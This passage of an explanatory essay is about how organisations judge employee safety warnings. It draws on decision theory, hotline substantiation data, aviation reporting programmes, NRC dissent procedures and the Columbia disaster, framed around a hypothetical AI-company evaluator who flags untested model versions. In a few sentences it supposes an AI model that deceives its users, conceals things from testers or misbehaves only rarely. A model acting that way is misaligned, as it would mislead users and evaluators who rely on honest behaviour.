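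Based on the garbled answers, about 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. A company that waits for a second complainant before it investigates would miss most such cases. More of these teams may have had a second victim, however, because the estimates rest on about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 workers.

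This experiment is closer to an ordinary workplace than the games and clubs are, because the workers were answering about their own supervisors and had real jobs to lose. It also suggests that ordinary surveys of retaliation miss people who are afraid to answer. Multiplying the American or Australian figures by four would be wrong, though, because those researchers asked different questions of people in different circumstances.

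To help measure a chilling effect, an AI company could use hard garbling to ask all its staff whether a manager had discouraged them from raising a safety concern. But it could not fairly dismiss a manager over a "yes" that a computer may have produced. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training or a more thorough annual review.

The method is much less useful for the evaluator's warning. Harassment happens to many people, and a company can write a yes-or-no question about it in advance. Her concern is about one log and one release, so the company would not have known to ask about it. A computer would have to invent plausible faults in other tests to hide her email among automatic ones, and somebody would have to investigate them all. Even then, the details might identify her, because few people at the company would have read that log.

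## Telling mistaken alarms from valid concerns: decision theory and hotline records

When the evaluator's email about the version numbers arrives, the head of release cannot know whether she is right. He only has to decide whether somebody should look. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a rule for this. Let *p* be the chance that the report is right, *L* the loss the company would avoid by finding out in time, and *c* the cost of looking. Looking is worthwhile if

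*pL* > *c*,

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *c* / *L*.

Invented figures show how low this threshold can be. Comparing the version numbers takes an hour and costs $150. Releasing an untested model carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that proper tests would prevent and that would cost $1 billion, mostly to strangers. *L* is then $1 million, and the check is worthwhile if the evaluator has more than about a one in 6,700 chance of being right. A manager who is 99 per cent sure that the evaluator is wrong should still have someone check, because the remaining 1 per cent is well above that threshold.

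If repeating the tests costs $200,000, including the delay, the manager should order them only when the chance that she is right exceeds 20 per cent. The email alone does not make that chance high enough. But suppose the hour's check shows that the numbers do differ. There could still be an innocent explanation, so he now puts the chance that she is right at 70 per cent. New tests would then avoid an expected loss of $700,000, well above their cost. Starting with the hour's check lets him avoid risking much money on his first impression.

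More serious harms lower the threshold further. If the accident would cost $100 billion, repeating the tests is worthwhile even if the evaluator has only a 1 in 500 chance of being right. A company that followed the rule perfectly could repeat its tests hundreds of times without finding a fault, so a long run of false alarms doesn't prove that it checks too much.

This rule could let an employee justify any investigation by imagining a large enough catastrophe. But investigators have limited time, and *c* includes the delay each check causes to other reports, so a company can rank reports by *pL* / *c* and start at the top. The evaluator's email ranks high because the check takes an hour. A general fear that the model might one day deceive its users ranks high only if somebody can think of a quick test for it. The rule is little help with such fears because two sensible people could disagree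 a hundredfold about *p*.

### How fear compares with a bad screen

Most companies have somebody screen concerns before investigating them in depth. Suppose an AI company's staff raise 200 concerns a year, of which 10 are valid, and the screener passes 80 per cent of the valid concerns and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones. Now suppose fear of retaliation halves reporting of both kinds.

| | Staff report freely | Fear halves reporting |
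|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 200 | 100 |
| Valid concerns raised | 10 | 5 |
| Valid concerns that pass the screen | 8 | 4 |
| Mistaken alarms that pass the screen | 19 | 9 or 10 |
| Valid concerns the company misses | 2 | 6 |

When staff report freely, 27 concerns pass the screen and only 8 are valid. Although the screener is doing well, staff raise so many more mistaken alarms than valid concerns that about seven in ten investigations find nothing. A manager who sees only the 19 investigations that found nothing may decide that staff should be discouraged from reporting.

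If the manager succeeds, the company catches four valid concerns instead of eight. It already misses two because of screening errors, and it now misses four more because people are afraid to speak up. Better screening can't make up for this, because even a perfect screener would find only the five valid concerns that people still raise. The manager is unlikely to notice the loss, because his investigators have half as much work and the share of investigations that find something is still about 30 per cent.

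Fear might deter mistaken alarms more than valid concerns, since people with weak evidence have more reason to worry. Suppose it stops 80 per cent of the mistaken alarms and only 20 per cent of the valid concerns. The screener would then pass 6.4 valid concerns and 3.8 mistaken ones in an average year. Compared with free reporting, the company avoids about 17 investigations but misses 1.6 more valid concerns. That is worthwhile only if missing a valid concern does less harm than carrying out ten or eleven investigations, which might be true of minor complaints. The assumed percentages are also optimistic, because employees often can't tell which kind of concern they have, and the most serious concerns tend to threaten the most powerful people.

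The company in this example also rejects 173 concerns, two of them valid. Investigating all 173 at $5,000 each would cost about $430,000 for each valid concern found, which would be worth paying to avoid a loss of $1 million. At the least, the company should investigate a random sample of the rejected concerns. Otherwise it cannot learn that its screener misses a fifth of the valid ones.

### Checking when nobody has complained

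A company can also frighten people by responding to their reports too predictably. Chassang and Padró i Miguel explain why in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), using a mathematical model with three players. An agent may misbehave, and a monitor sees whether he does. The monitor reports to a principal, who can't verify the report and must decide whether to intervene. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

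Imagine that the AI company's auditors open a test log whenever an evaluator complains about it, and never otherwise. The head of release tells an evaluator that if auditors ever open his logs, she will not work on another release. He doesn't have to find out whether she complained, because an audit would prove it. If the threat works, she stays silent, the auditors stay away, and he never has to carry it out. Hearing no complaints, the auditors may believe that all is well.

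In the model, the solution is for the principal to sometimes intervene without a report, which makes intervention a less reliable sign that somebody reported. Suppose evaluators complain about 5 releases in every 100. The auditors check those 5 and a random fifth of the other 95, which is 19 more. Only 5 of the 24 audits, or about 21 per cent, now follow a complaint. If the head of release punishes the evaluator after every audit, he will usually punish someone who kept quiet, and he will lose staff he needs. An evaluator also gains less by staying silent, since the auditors may come anyway.

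In the example, this protection gives the auditors almost five times as much work, and most of the teams they disturb have done nothing to attract suspicion. Random audits do make up for some of this by finding faults that nobody reported. If the company can't do that many audits, it can make audits less revealing only by leaving some reports without a visible response, which would be reckless for a warning about Friday's release. A check that the head of release can't see would avoid the problem. For example, somebody who uses the logs every day could compare two version numbers without his noticing.

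Random audits could help the evaluator where hard garbling could not, because an auditor could plausibly have noticed the version numbers without her. But the audits have to be routine before she complains, and she has to complain to the auditors, because once she has emailed the head of release, he knows who raised the matter.

In the model, the number of reports depends on both the amount of misconduct and how the principal responds to reports. If complaints double after a company changes its policy, conduct may have worsened or people may have become less afraid to report it. Records from real hotlines have the same ambiguity.

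### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

In an article reprinted by the hotline provider NAVEX Global (2018), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that many leadership teams had set a goal of zero hotline reports. They pointed out that a company can easily reach this goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

Stubben and Welch's main study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), suggests that low hotline use is a bad sign. They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. They summarised an earlier version, covering over 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured hotline use in three ways, including the number of reports. A company one standard deviation above another in hotline use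 (roughly the gap between an average company and one busier than five-sixths of the rest) had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that greater hotline use was associated with more reports to regulators.

The correlation between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits could be misleading. Bad conduct probably doesn't explain it, because it should produce more of both. Good management is a more plausible explanation, since competent managers may both encourage people to use the hotline and avoid disputes that end in court. In the 2018 version of the paper, companies with busy hotlines were more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use theirs actively, so companies with active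 hotlines differed from the others in more than hotline use. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, particularly harm to strangers that may take years to appear.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) offers some further support. It found that after employees accused companies in complaints to the US government, the companies' financial misreporting fell compared with that of control firms for at least two years. Government attention could explain some of this decline, and an internal report does not bring that attention.

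None of this proves that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. It does make a poor case for treating a rise in reports as bad news.

### How many reports investigators confirm

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* is the largest recent collection of substantiation rates, the share of reports that investigators find at least partly correct. It covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation's rate was 44 per cent, down from 46 per cent in 2024. The rate depends heavily on the subject of the report.

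| Subject of report | Substantiated, 2024 | Substantiated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 90% | 83% |
| Product quality and safety | 59% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 70% | 64% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 61% | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 33% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 18% | 16% |

The rates in this table partly reflect how hard each kind of claim is to confirm, so they can't be used to rank reporters by honesty or care. An investigator can inspect a broken guard rail or a faulty product, but to confirm retaliation she has to establish a manager's motive, often while working for the same employer. The 16 per cent rate for retaliation is equally consistent with many employees misjudging their managers and with many managers hiding their reasons.

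Substantiation rates also vary far more between organisations than differences in employees' honesty could plausibly explain. Even without the highest and lowest tenth of organisations, the rates run from 8 to 83 per cent. Some organisations probably label the same result differently. Under NAVEX's definitions, a report is unsubstantiated only if it proves "inaccurate as reported", and cases with insufficient information are left out of the rate. Suppose investigators close 100 reports, confirming 33, refuting 42 and leaving 25 unresolved for lack of information. The substantiation rate is 33 out of 75, or 44 per cent. An investigator who labelled the 25 unresolved cases "unsubstantiated" would report a rate of 33 per cent from the same findings.

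An unsubstantiated report is therefore not necessarily false. If the company overwrote the log before anybody read it, an investigator could neither confirm nor refute the evaluator's claim. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". The evaluator's claim would still fit that definition after a failed investigation.

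Anonymous reports show why it is hard to tell mistaken alarms from valid concerns. NAVEX gives a median substantiation rate of 34 per cent for anonymous reports and 50 per cent for named ones. People may be more careless when nobody knows who they are. But anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, because investigators can't call the reporter with questions, and at the median organisation only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

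Australia's figures are lower. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025), the corporate regulator, asked 134 companies about whistleblowing between July 2024 and June 2025. The companies counted 8,095 disclosures, and AAP's *Slow whistleblower reform take up in corporate sector* reported that a quarter were substantiated. *ASIC Report 827*, by Elker, a company that sells reporting systems, gives the figure as about 24 per cent, counting only disclosures that fell within the scheme and that companies investigated. The Australian figure covers a narrower class of reports than the 44 per cent figure and appears to pool all the companies instead of taking the median one, so the gap between them doesn't show that Australians raise more mistaken alarms. Both figures rely on results that the organisations supplied themselves.

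All these rates are far above the 5 per cent in the screening example, and the threshold that justifies an hour's check is lower still. But nearly half the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, and only 0.7 per cent concern product quality and safety, so a confirmed report may involve nothing more serious than rudeness. The figures are a reason to doubt managers who assume that almost every complaint is baseless, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often a warning about an AI model is right.

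A company should also avoid using its substantiation rate as a target. It could raise the rate by frightening away everybody who is unsure.

### Second-hand reports

In a study of more than two million internal whistleblowing reports from 2004 to 2017, Stubben and Welch found that managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), a later summary of research on reports from the same period, describes managers as nearly twice as likely to do so. Yet people often assume that a report deserves attention only if its author saw the problem herself. The inspector general for the American intelligence agencies once used a form headed "FIRST-HAND INFORMATION REQUIRED", which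 ruled out finding an urgent concern credible on second-hand knowledge alone.

Stubben and Welch suggest that people with first-hand knowledge of wrongdoing may keep quiet because they took part in it. People are also more willing to make petty complaints, such as reporting a colleague for moving a stapler, on their own behalf than on someone else's.

Subject matter could explain part of the difference in substantiation rates between second-hand and first-hand reports. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that second-hand reports are more likely to concern accounting or business integrity. In NAVEX's 2025 data, the median substantiation rate was 50 per cent for accounting and 39 per cent for workplace conduct.

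Managers' own assumptions may explain more of it. In experiments described in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), managers found first-hand reports less credible because they suspected the employee of self-interest, whereas they assumed that people pass on other people's concerns only when those concerns are legitimate. Yet managers say they find first-hand accounts more credible, according to Harvard Business Review. If managers apply the same suspicion to real reports, some first-hand reports go unsubstantiated because managers distrust the reporter, and the substantiation rate partly measures that trust.

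This evidence shows that a company would lose useful warnings by rejecting hearsay, though not that hearsay is more accurate than observation. If a colleague of the evaluator reports that "someone on the testing team" saw the wrong version number, the sensible response is to find the log.

### What to look for in the claim

In the screening example, screening raised the odds that a concern was valid eightfold, from 1:19 to 8:19, because the screener passed 80 per cent of valid concerns and only 10 per cent of mistaken ones. Any feature of a report can help in the same way if it appears more often in valid concerns than in mistaken alarms. A feature can also help by making the concern easier to check, whatever its effect on the odds.

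First-hand access can make a report easier to check and less likely to be mistaken. A person who read the log can say where it is and what else was in it, and fewer people could have misunderstood something along the way. Whoever receives the report should therefore ask the evaluator how she knows. If she heard it from somebody else, that person is the next one to ask.

Specific details mainly make a report quicker to check. Investigating "the tests don't cover the product" could take weeks, but checking "the log for Tuesday's biological-weapons test shows an older version number than the release file" takes an hour. Liars can invent details too, so details should count only if somebody can check them. Early warnings about unfamiliar dangers are often vague for honest reasons. The company can ask a technical colleague to help the reporter turn such a warning into a testable claim, instead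 of marking her down for vagueness.

A prediction is checkable if the evidence should look different depending on whether the reporter is right or wrong. If the evaluator is right, the tests finished before engineers created the final version of the model, so a single set of later results would refute her. By contrast, "this model will cause trouble eventually" fits almost any outcome. The evaluator and whoever investigates should agree on the prediction before anyone checks, so that neither can reinterpret an awkward result.

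Finally, a second person should try to reproduce the finding. She should get the log from the company's server, not from the evaluator's email, and work out which version it describes before hearing the evaluator's conclusion. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both relied on the same faulty display. At Delta, several people seemed to agree about Petitt's state of mind, but they were relying largely on one short statement. If the second person can't reproduce the finding, it may still be correct, because some faults appear only occasionally. A model that misbehaves on average once in 500 attempts will usually behave well in the first 100.

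### Why the reporter's character says little about a log

Managers may instead look at how the reporter behaves, what she wants, whether she is loyal and whether she is well. Each could slightly change the odds that she is right, but none is likely to change the decision about a technical claim.

Demeanour is a poor guide to whether a concern is valid, because people who are right can be as distressed as people who are wrong. An evaluator who has found a real danger and received no reply for a week has good reason to sound agitated. If 60 per cent of people with valid concerns are upset by the time a manager meets them, and so are 60 per cent of people with mistaken ones, then seeing that someone is upset doesn't change the probability that their concern is valid.

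The reporter's motive is more relevant. The research on second-hand reports suggests that self-interest produces many trivial complaints, and a person with a grudge may lie. But a grudge can also make someone read a rival's logs more carefully. Suppose the manager gave the evaluator a 1 in 100 chance of being right, then halved it on learning that she dislikes the head of release. A 1 in 200 chance is still over 30 times the threshold for comparing the version numbers, and her dislike hardly matters once that comparison is made.

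A manager who asks about an employee's loyalty usually wants to know whether she will drop the subject when he asks. People with weak evidence may find it easier to drop a concern than people with strong evidence, so persistence could even count slightly in her favour. But it could equally be stubbornness, and the log is a much better way to find out whether her concern is valid.

A diagnosis also doesn't change what is in the log. A person can be unwell and still be right, and Mollath was right about the bank whether or not he was ill. If the evaluator's manager is worried about her, the company can offer her help while somebody else compares the numbers.

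### When the source does matter

Some claims depend on the credibility of the person who makes them. If the evaluator says the head of release told her to use the old model when they were alone in a corridor, an investigator has to weigh her memory and honesty against his. The investigator can ask whether either of them wrote anything down that day and whether their accounts have changed. An illness might be relevant if it affected the evaluator's memory of the conversation, but a diagnosis alone would not show that it did. The investigator should examine the head of release's reliability just as closely, since he has more to lose.

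Expert judgement is harder to assess separately from the expert. An experienced tester may suspect that a model is concealing something before she can point to a particular answer that shows it. Her past accuracy with similar models is then evidence, and the company may reasonably act on her hunch sooner than on a newcomer's. Past accuracy is also evidence when the company must decide before it can finish checking a concern.

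A track record is useful only if the company keeps it fairly. The company should compare a concern with the person's earlier concerns of the same kind, because someone who is often wrong about office politics may be excellent at reading logs. It should also count only concerns that somebody properly investigated. If managers ignored the evaluator's last five warnings and recorded them as unfounded, her record shows only how they treated her warnings. Even if all five were mistaken, that would seldom justify ignoring a sixth that takes an hour to check, although it might justify asking her to include the log with her next warning.

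## Reporting and dissent procedures in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have spent decades working out who should receive an employee's warning and who should check it. They adopted many of their procedures after a disaster or scandal in which somebody had known of the danger beforehand. Aviation's programmes mainly collect reports of hazards and honest mistakes from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The American nuclear regulator and NASA also have procedures for experts who think a technical decision is wrong.

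### Aviation reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia descended too early because its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. It hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

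The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone, including pilots and mechanics, can send NASA a report with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Two analysts read the report within five working days and may phone the sender with questions, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They then return the strip to the sender, delete anything in the report that could identify the sender or anyone else, and destroy the original. NASA knows the sender's name for a short time but never gives it to the FAA or the sender's employer. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), there had been no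 breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

If the report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert an organisation with the authority to fix it, but they can't order a fix. The reporter gets back only the stamped strip. Nobody rules on whether she was right, so she has no decision to appeal.

The strip is worth keeping because it can protect her licence. The FAA may not use her report to punish her. If it learns of her mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. Her mistake must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have sent her report within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it, and have no violation on record from the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents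 to the authorities without removing names, so a reporter who overlooks that exclusion can lose her confidentiality as well as her immunity.

A careless pilot can use the waiver to escape a suspension by filling in a form, but only if she did not break the rule on purpose. The violation may still go on her record, and if it does, she can't use the waiver again for five years. The FAA can also still act against a pilot who is not competent to fly. In exchange for waiving some suspensions, it hears about many mistakes that pilots would otherwise have kept to themselves.

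The best evidence that ASRS works is the list of hazards fixed after its alerts. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a surface in use. That year the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and it set a date for correcting them. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments, but many people worked on that rule, so the reports' effect is harder to judge.

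By April 2026 ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be accurate and useful. Several may describe the same event, and researchers use them to study problems such as fatigue that no single repair would solve.

### A committee of company, union and regulator

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees file safety reports with their own company. The program began as a trial with one airline's pilots, according to FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, and by January 2009 it covered 73 carriers. The current rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020).

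The report goes to a programme manager, usually at the company, who can remove the employee's name before passing it to a committee of three. One member represents the company's management, one represents the employees or their union, and one is an FAA inspector. The committee investigates, decides whether to accept the report into the programme, and recommends changes. All three members must find the result acceptable, even if not ideal. If they can't agree about an apparent violation or somebody's medical fitness, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

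The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the company may not use the report to discipline her. She may have to retrain, but the training stays out of her personnel file. She can ask about progress and receives a reply when the committee closes the case. The committee excludes reckless or intentional violations and reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If the FAA investigates a suspicion of this kind, such as drinking, and finds it unfounded, the report goes back to the committee, and this is the nearest thing to an appeal.

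Two of the rules address problems that arose in Petitt's case and Clement's. If a report raises a question about a pilot's health, the committee must tell the FAA's regional flight surgeon, who works with the company's medical staff. At Delta, a company lawyer contacted and briefed the psychiatrist. When a committee recommends a change to the company's procedures, the company may refuse, but the reason must be recorded in the programme's database. A manager can still make a bad decision, but he can't leave the warning unanswered and later say that nobody raised it.

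The committee's balance depends on who sits on it. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a case in El Paso. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots filed a report within a day, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's member, who had flown for the same airline, did not see the report until the committee met a week after the accident, although the airline and the union had received it immediately. When another inspector complained about the decision, the FAA's member passed confidential information from the complaint to the airline.

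The auditors thought the committee should never have taken the case. The programme waives punishment in exchange for information that would otherwise stay hidden, and the government investigates every fatal accident anyway. The auditors also found that committees struggled to interpret "intentional disregard for safety", which the FAA had not defined. The 2020 rules define both reckless and intentional conduct.

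Some committees misread the programme as an amnesty and thought any corrective action inappropriate, while many pilots mistook even an extra simulator session for punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways withdrew from the programme after disputes over how people who filed reports had been treated. Delta's pilots withdrew for similar reasons in December 2006 and returned in January 2009, so a reporting programme can evidently take years to recover from a dispute over a few cases.

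The auditors also wanted to know how many other accidents the committees had accepted, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the airlines' records. The secrecy that encourages pilots to report also makes it hard for outsiders to check what companies do with the reports. The auditors did see quarterly summaries, in which some airlines kept reporting the same problems and proposing the same remedies.

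### What the number of reports can show

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reported that NASA called that year's surge a sign of a healthy safety culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP for smaller operators, saw its own reports fall in 2025 and found that encouraging too, because its members might be flying more safely. Either interpretation may be right, but these counts are as ambiguous as those from company hotlines.

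The Air Charter Safety Foundation seems aware that a fall in reports is hard to interpret. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the weather, better training and lower participation as possible reasons. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation promises to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". The FAA had the opposite problem when air traffic controllers' recorded errors rose in 2009 and 2010, just after it introduced a reporting programme for them. The FAA's *Management Challenge* acknowledges that it was unclear whether controllers were making more errors or reporting more of them.

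The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. ASRS intake fell by 39 per cent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA (2021) attributed to the pandemic's effect on flights. The waiver also rewards pilots for reporting their own mistakes, so some file reports for protection. The counts show that people use ASRS, an achievement for a system that depends on trust, but not how many people stay silent. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment kept some airlines and staff out of the FAA's voluntary programmes, especially at smaller carriers. GAO also found that the FAA lacked detailed information about why particular carriers stayed out.

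Airline accidents are too rare for accident rates to show whether a reporting programme works. In 1988 GAO found no statistically significant differences in accident rates among similar airlines. An airline with an excellent reporting programme and one with none could easily have the same accident record for years. Flying has become much safer since the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody can separate the contribution of ASRS. NASA, which runs the system, calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

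### Objecting inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Its staff have two formal ways to dispute its technical judgements, one for before the agency has made a decision and one for after.

An employee can use the non-concurrence process while a document is still a draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, for example, describes a draft inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. A reviewer who disagrees with such a draft can submit a written objection under her own name instead of signing the draft, and the managers responsible have to respond before they issue the document. If they issue it and she still disagrees, she can move to the second procedure.

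The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion program covers dissent from positions the agency has already adopted. A directive sets out the steps (NRC, 2023). An employee or contractor first tries to settle the matter informally, then submits an opinion. The head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, consults the submitter and sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports its conclusions, and the office head decides and gives the submitter written reasons. A manager can stand in for a submitter who does not want to deal with the decision-maker directly.

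The submitter can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. She can also go to the inspector general or Congress at any time. If the opinion seems to point to an immediate danger, managers are supposed to act without waiting for the panel.

An objection could take many months to resolve. In November 2008 Eric Leeds, who ran the NRC office that oversees reactors, appointed three people to examine an objection to how the agency was closing a long-standing safety issue. The issue was whether debris from a broken pipe could block the pumps that cool a reactor after an accident. *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008) gives the panel's instructions. By July 2009 the case was on appeal, and Leeds was sending his superior a statement of his views, according to the case file the agency published (NRC, 2010). The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days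 for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total.

The panel's independence is limited because it only advises the office head, who makes the decision and may run the office whose position is in dispute. This resembles the head of release ruling on the evaluator's email, except that the office head must first read a panel's report and must justify his decision in writing to someone who can appeal.

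A low rate of overturning managers, which critics of such panels often point out, would be weak evidence of bias. Informal discussion should settle the clearest errors before anyone files, and in the remaining disputes both sides may have a reasonable case. Counting reversals also misses decisions that reject an opinion but order further work on the problem it raised. A more useful test is whether the written reasons in the files answer the technical objection. For example, if a submitter objects to the size of a filter and the office head replies that she has misunderstood agency policy, the reply does not answer her objection.

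Because the procedure puts staff objections in writing, outsiders can ask to see them. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked it for non-concurrences that staff had filed, along with its justification for each change.

### Whether the staff trust these procedures

The NRC's inspector general called the non-concurrence process "a valuable tool" that generally worked as intended but needed improvement (*Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*). Surveys of staff who formally dissented are much less favourable. In a 2013 survey by the agency's enforcement office, 75 per cent of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after formally objecting, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Utility Dive reported that all respondents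 to a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion.

These percentages come from very small groups. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, so "all" could mean a handful of people. Those who felt badly treated may also have been more likely to reply, and some may have had poor reviews for other reasons. Still, Renee Pedersen, whose study included the survey results, had no obvious reason to make the two programmes look bad. She had managed both for years and circulated her report in January 2018, the month she retired, according to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

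Wider surveys of the staff had similar results. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, cites a 2015 finding that 13 per cent of NRC workers said they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. It also cites findings that only 15 per cent would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing opinion program, and that 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. Fear probably can't explain all of this reluctance, since far more workers were unwilling to use the differing opinion program (85 per cent) than feared reprisal for disclosing a violation (13 per cent). Many may simply prefer to talk to a supervisor, or may doubt that months of paperwork would change anything. But a 2015 survey by the NRC Office of the Inspector General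 also found that staff worried about "potential negative consequences" of using either procedure.

By 2000, three reviews had already found that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still feared reprisal, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. For decades, the NRC had a written procedure, a ban on reprisals and repeated audits, but these did not remove the fear.

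In March 2026 the NRC changed both procedures to make them faster (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). It now aims to settle a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days instead of 59, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 instead of 135. Staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished. The agency uses a screening tool to rank objections by their importance to safety and gives more effort to the serious ones. Mike King, its top staff official, said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant".

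Speed helps the objector too, because a correct answer comes too late once the plant has its licence. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences, so they provide little evidence that a panel can deal with a hard engineering question in a month. The screening also requires someone to judge how serious the problem is before it is investigated, and the objector and her managers often disagree about how serious it is. If a screener wrongly ranks a serious concern as minor, the agency will spend too little time on it to find the mistake.

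### Millstone

The NRC also polices how nuclear companies treat their employees. Its best-known intervention was at Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer there, realised in 1992 that the company was moving all the fuel from one reactor into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. He argued with managers for about two years before going to the NRC, where some staff already knew of the practice. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996.

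By that spring all three reactors had shut down, and inspectors were finding many other departures from the plant's licences. In October the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an outside team, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee it. The team, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed staff, examined how managers dealt with complaints and reported its findings to the NRC as well as the company.

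The NRC made the treatment of dissenters a condition of restarting the plant. Someone outside the company had to confirm that employees would use its dissent policy, so publishing one was not enough. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, while the third never ran again.

The restarts are weaker evidence of success than they seem, because they show only that the regulator was satisfied. Employees knew that a bad report from the overseers could keep the plant closed and put them out of work, so some may have sounded more confident than they felt. The NRC had missed the problem itself, so it had an interest in calling the repair a success. Few companies also face the pressure that Northeast Utilities did. It lost electricity sales every month the plant stayed closed, which gave it a reason to win its engineers' trust. It had no such reason when Galatis was objecting alone.

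In 2026, NRC inspectors found a "Chilled Work Environment" at the nuclear company Holtec (NRC, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the agency has intervened at plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the NRC itself.

### Columbia and the right to a written answer

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied the launch film could not tell how much damage it had done. Over the following week, NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the board that later investigated the accident. The Defense Department might have been able to take the pictures.

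Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who formally required the pictures. Nobody she asked said they did, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department. Her enquiries did not reach the engineers who wanted the pictures. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email that called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, and mentioned NASA's own posters telling staff to speak up about safety. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

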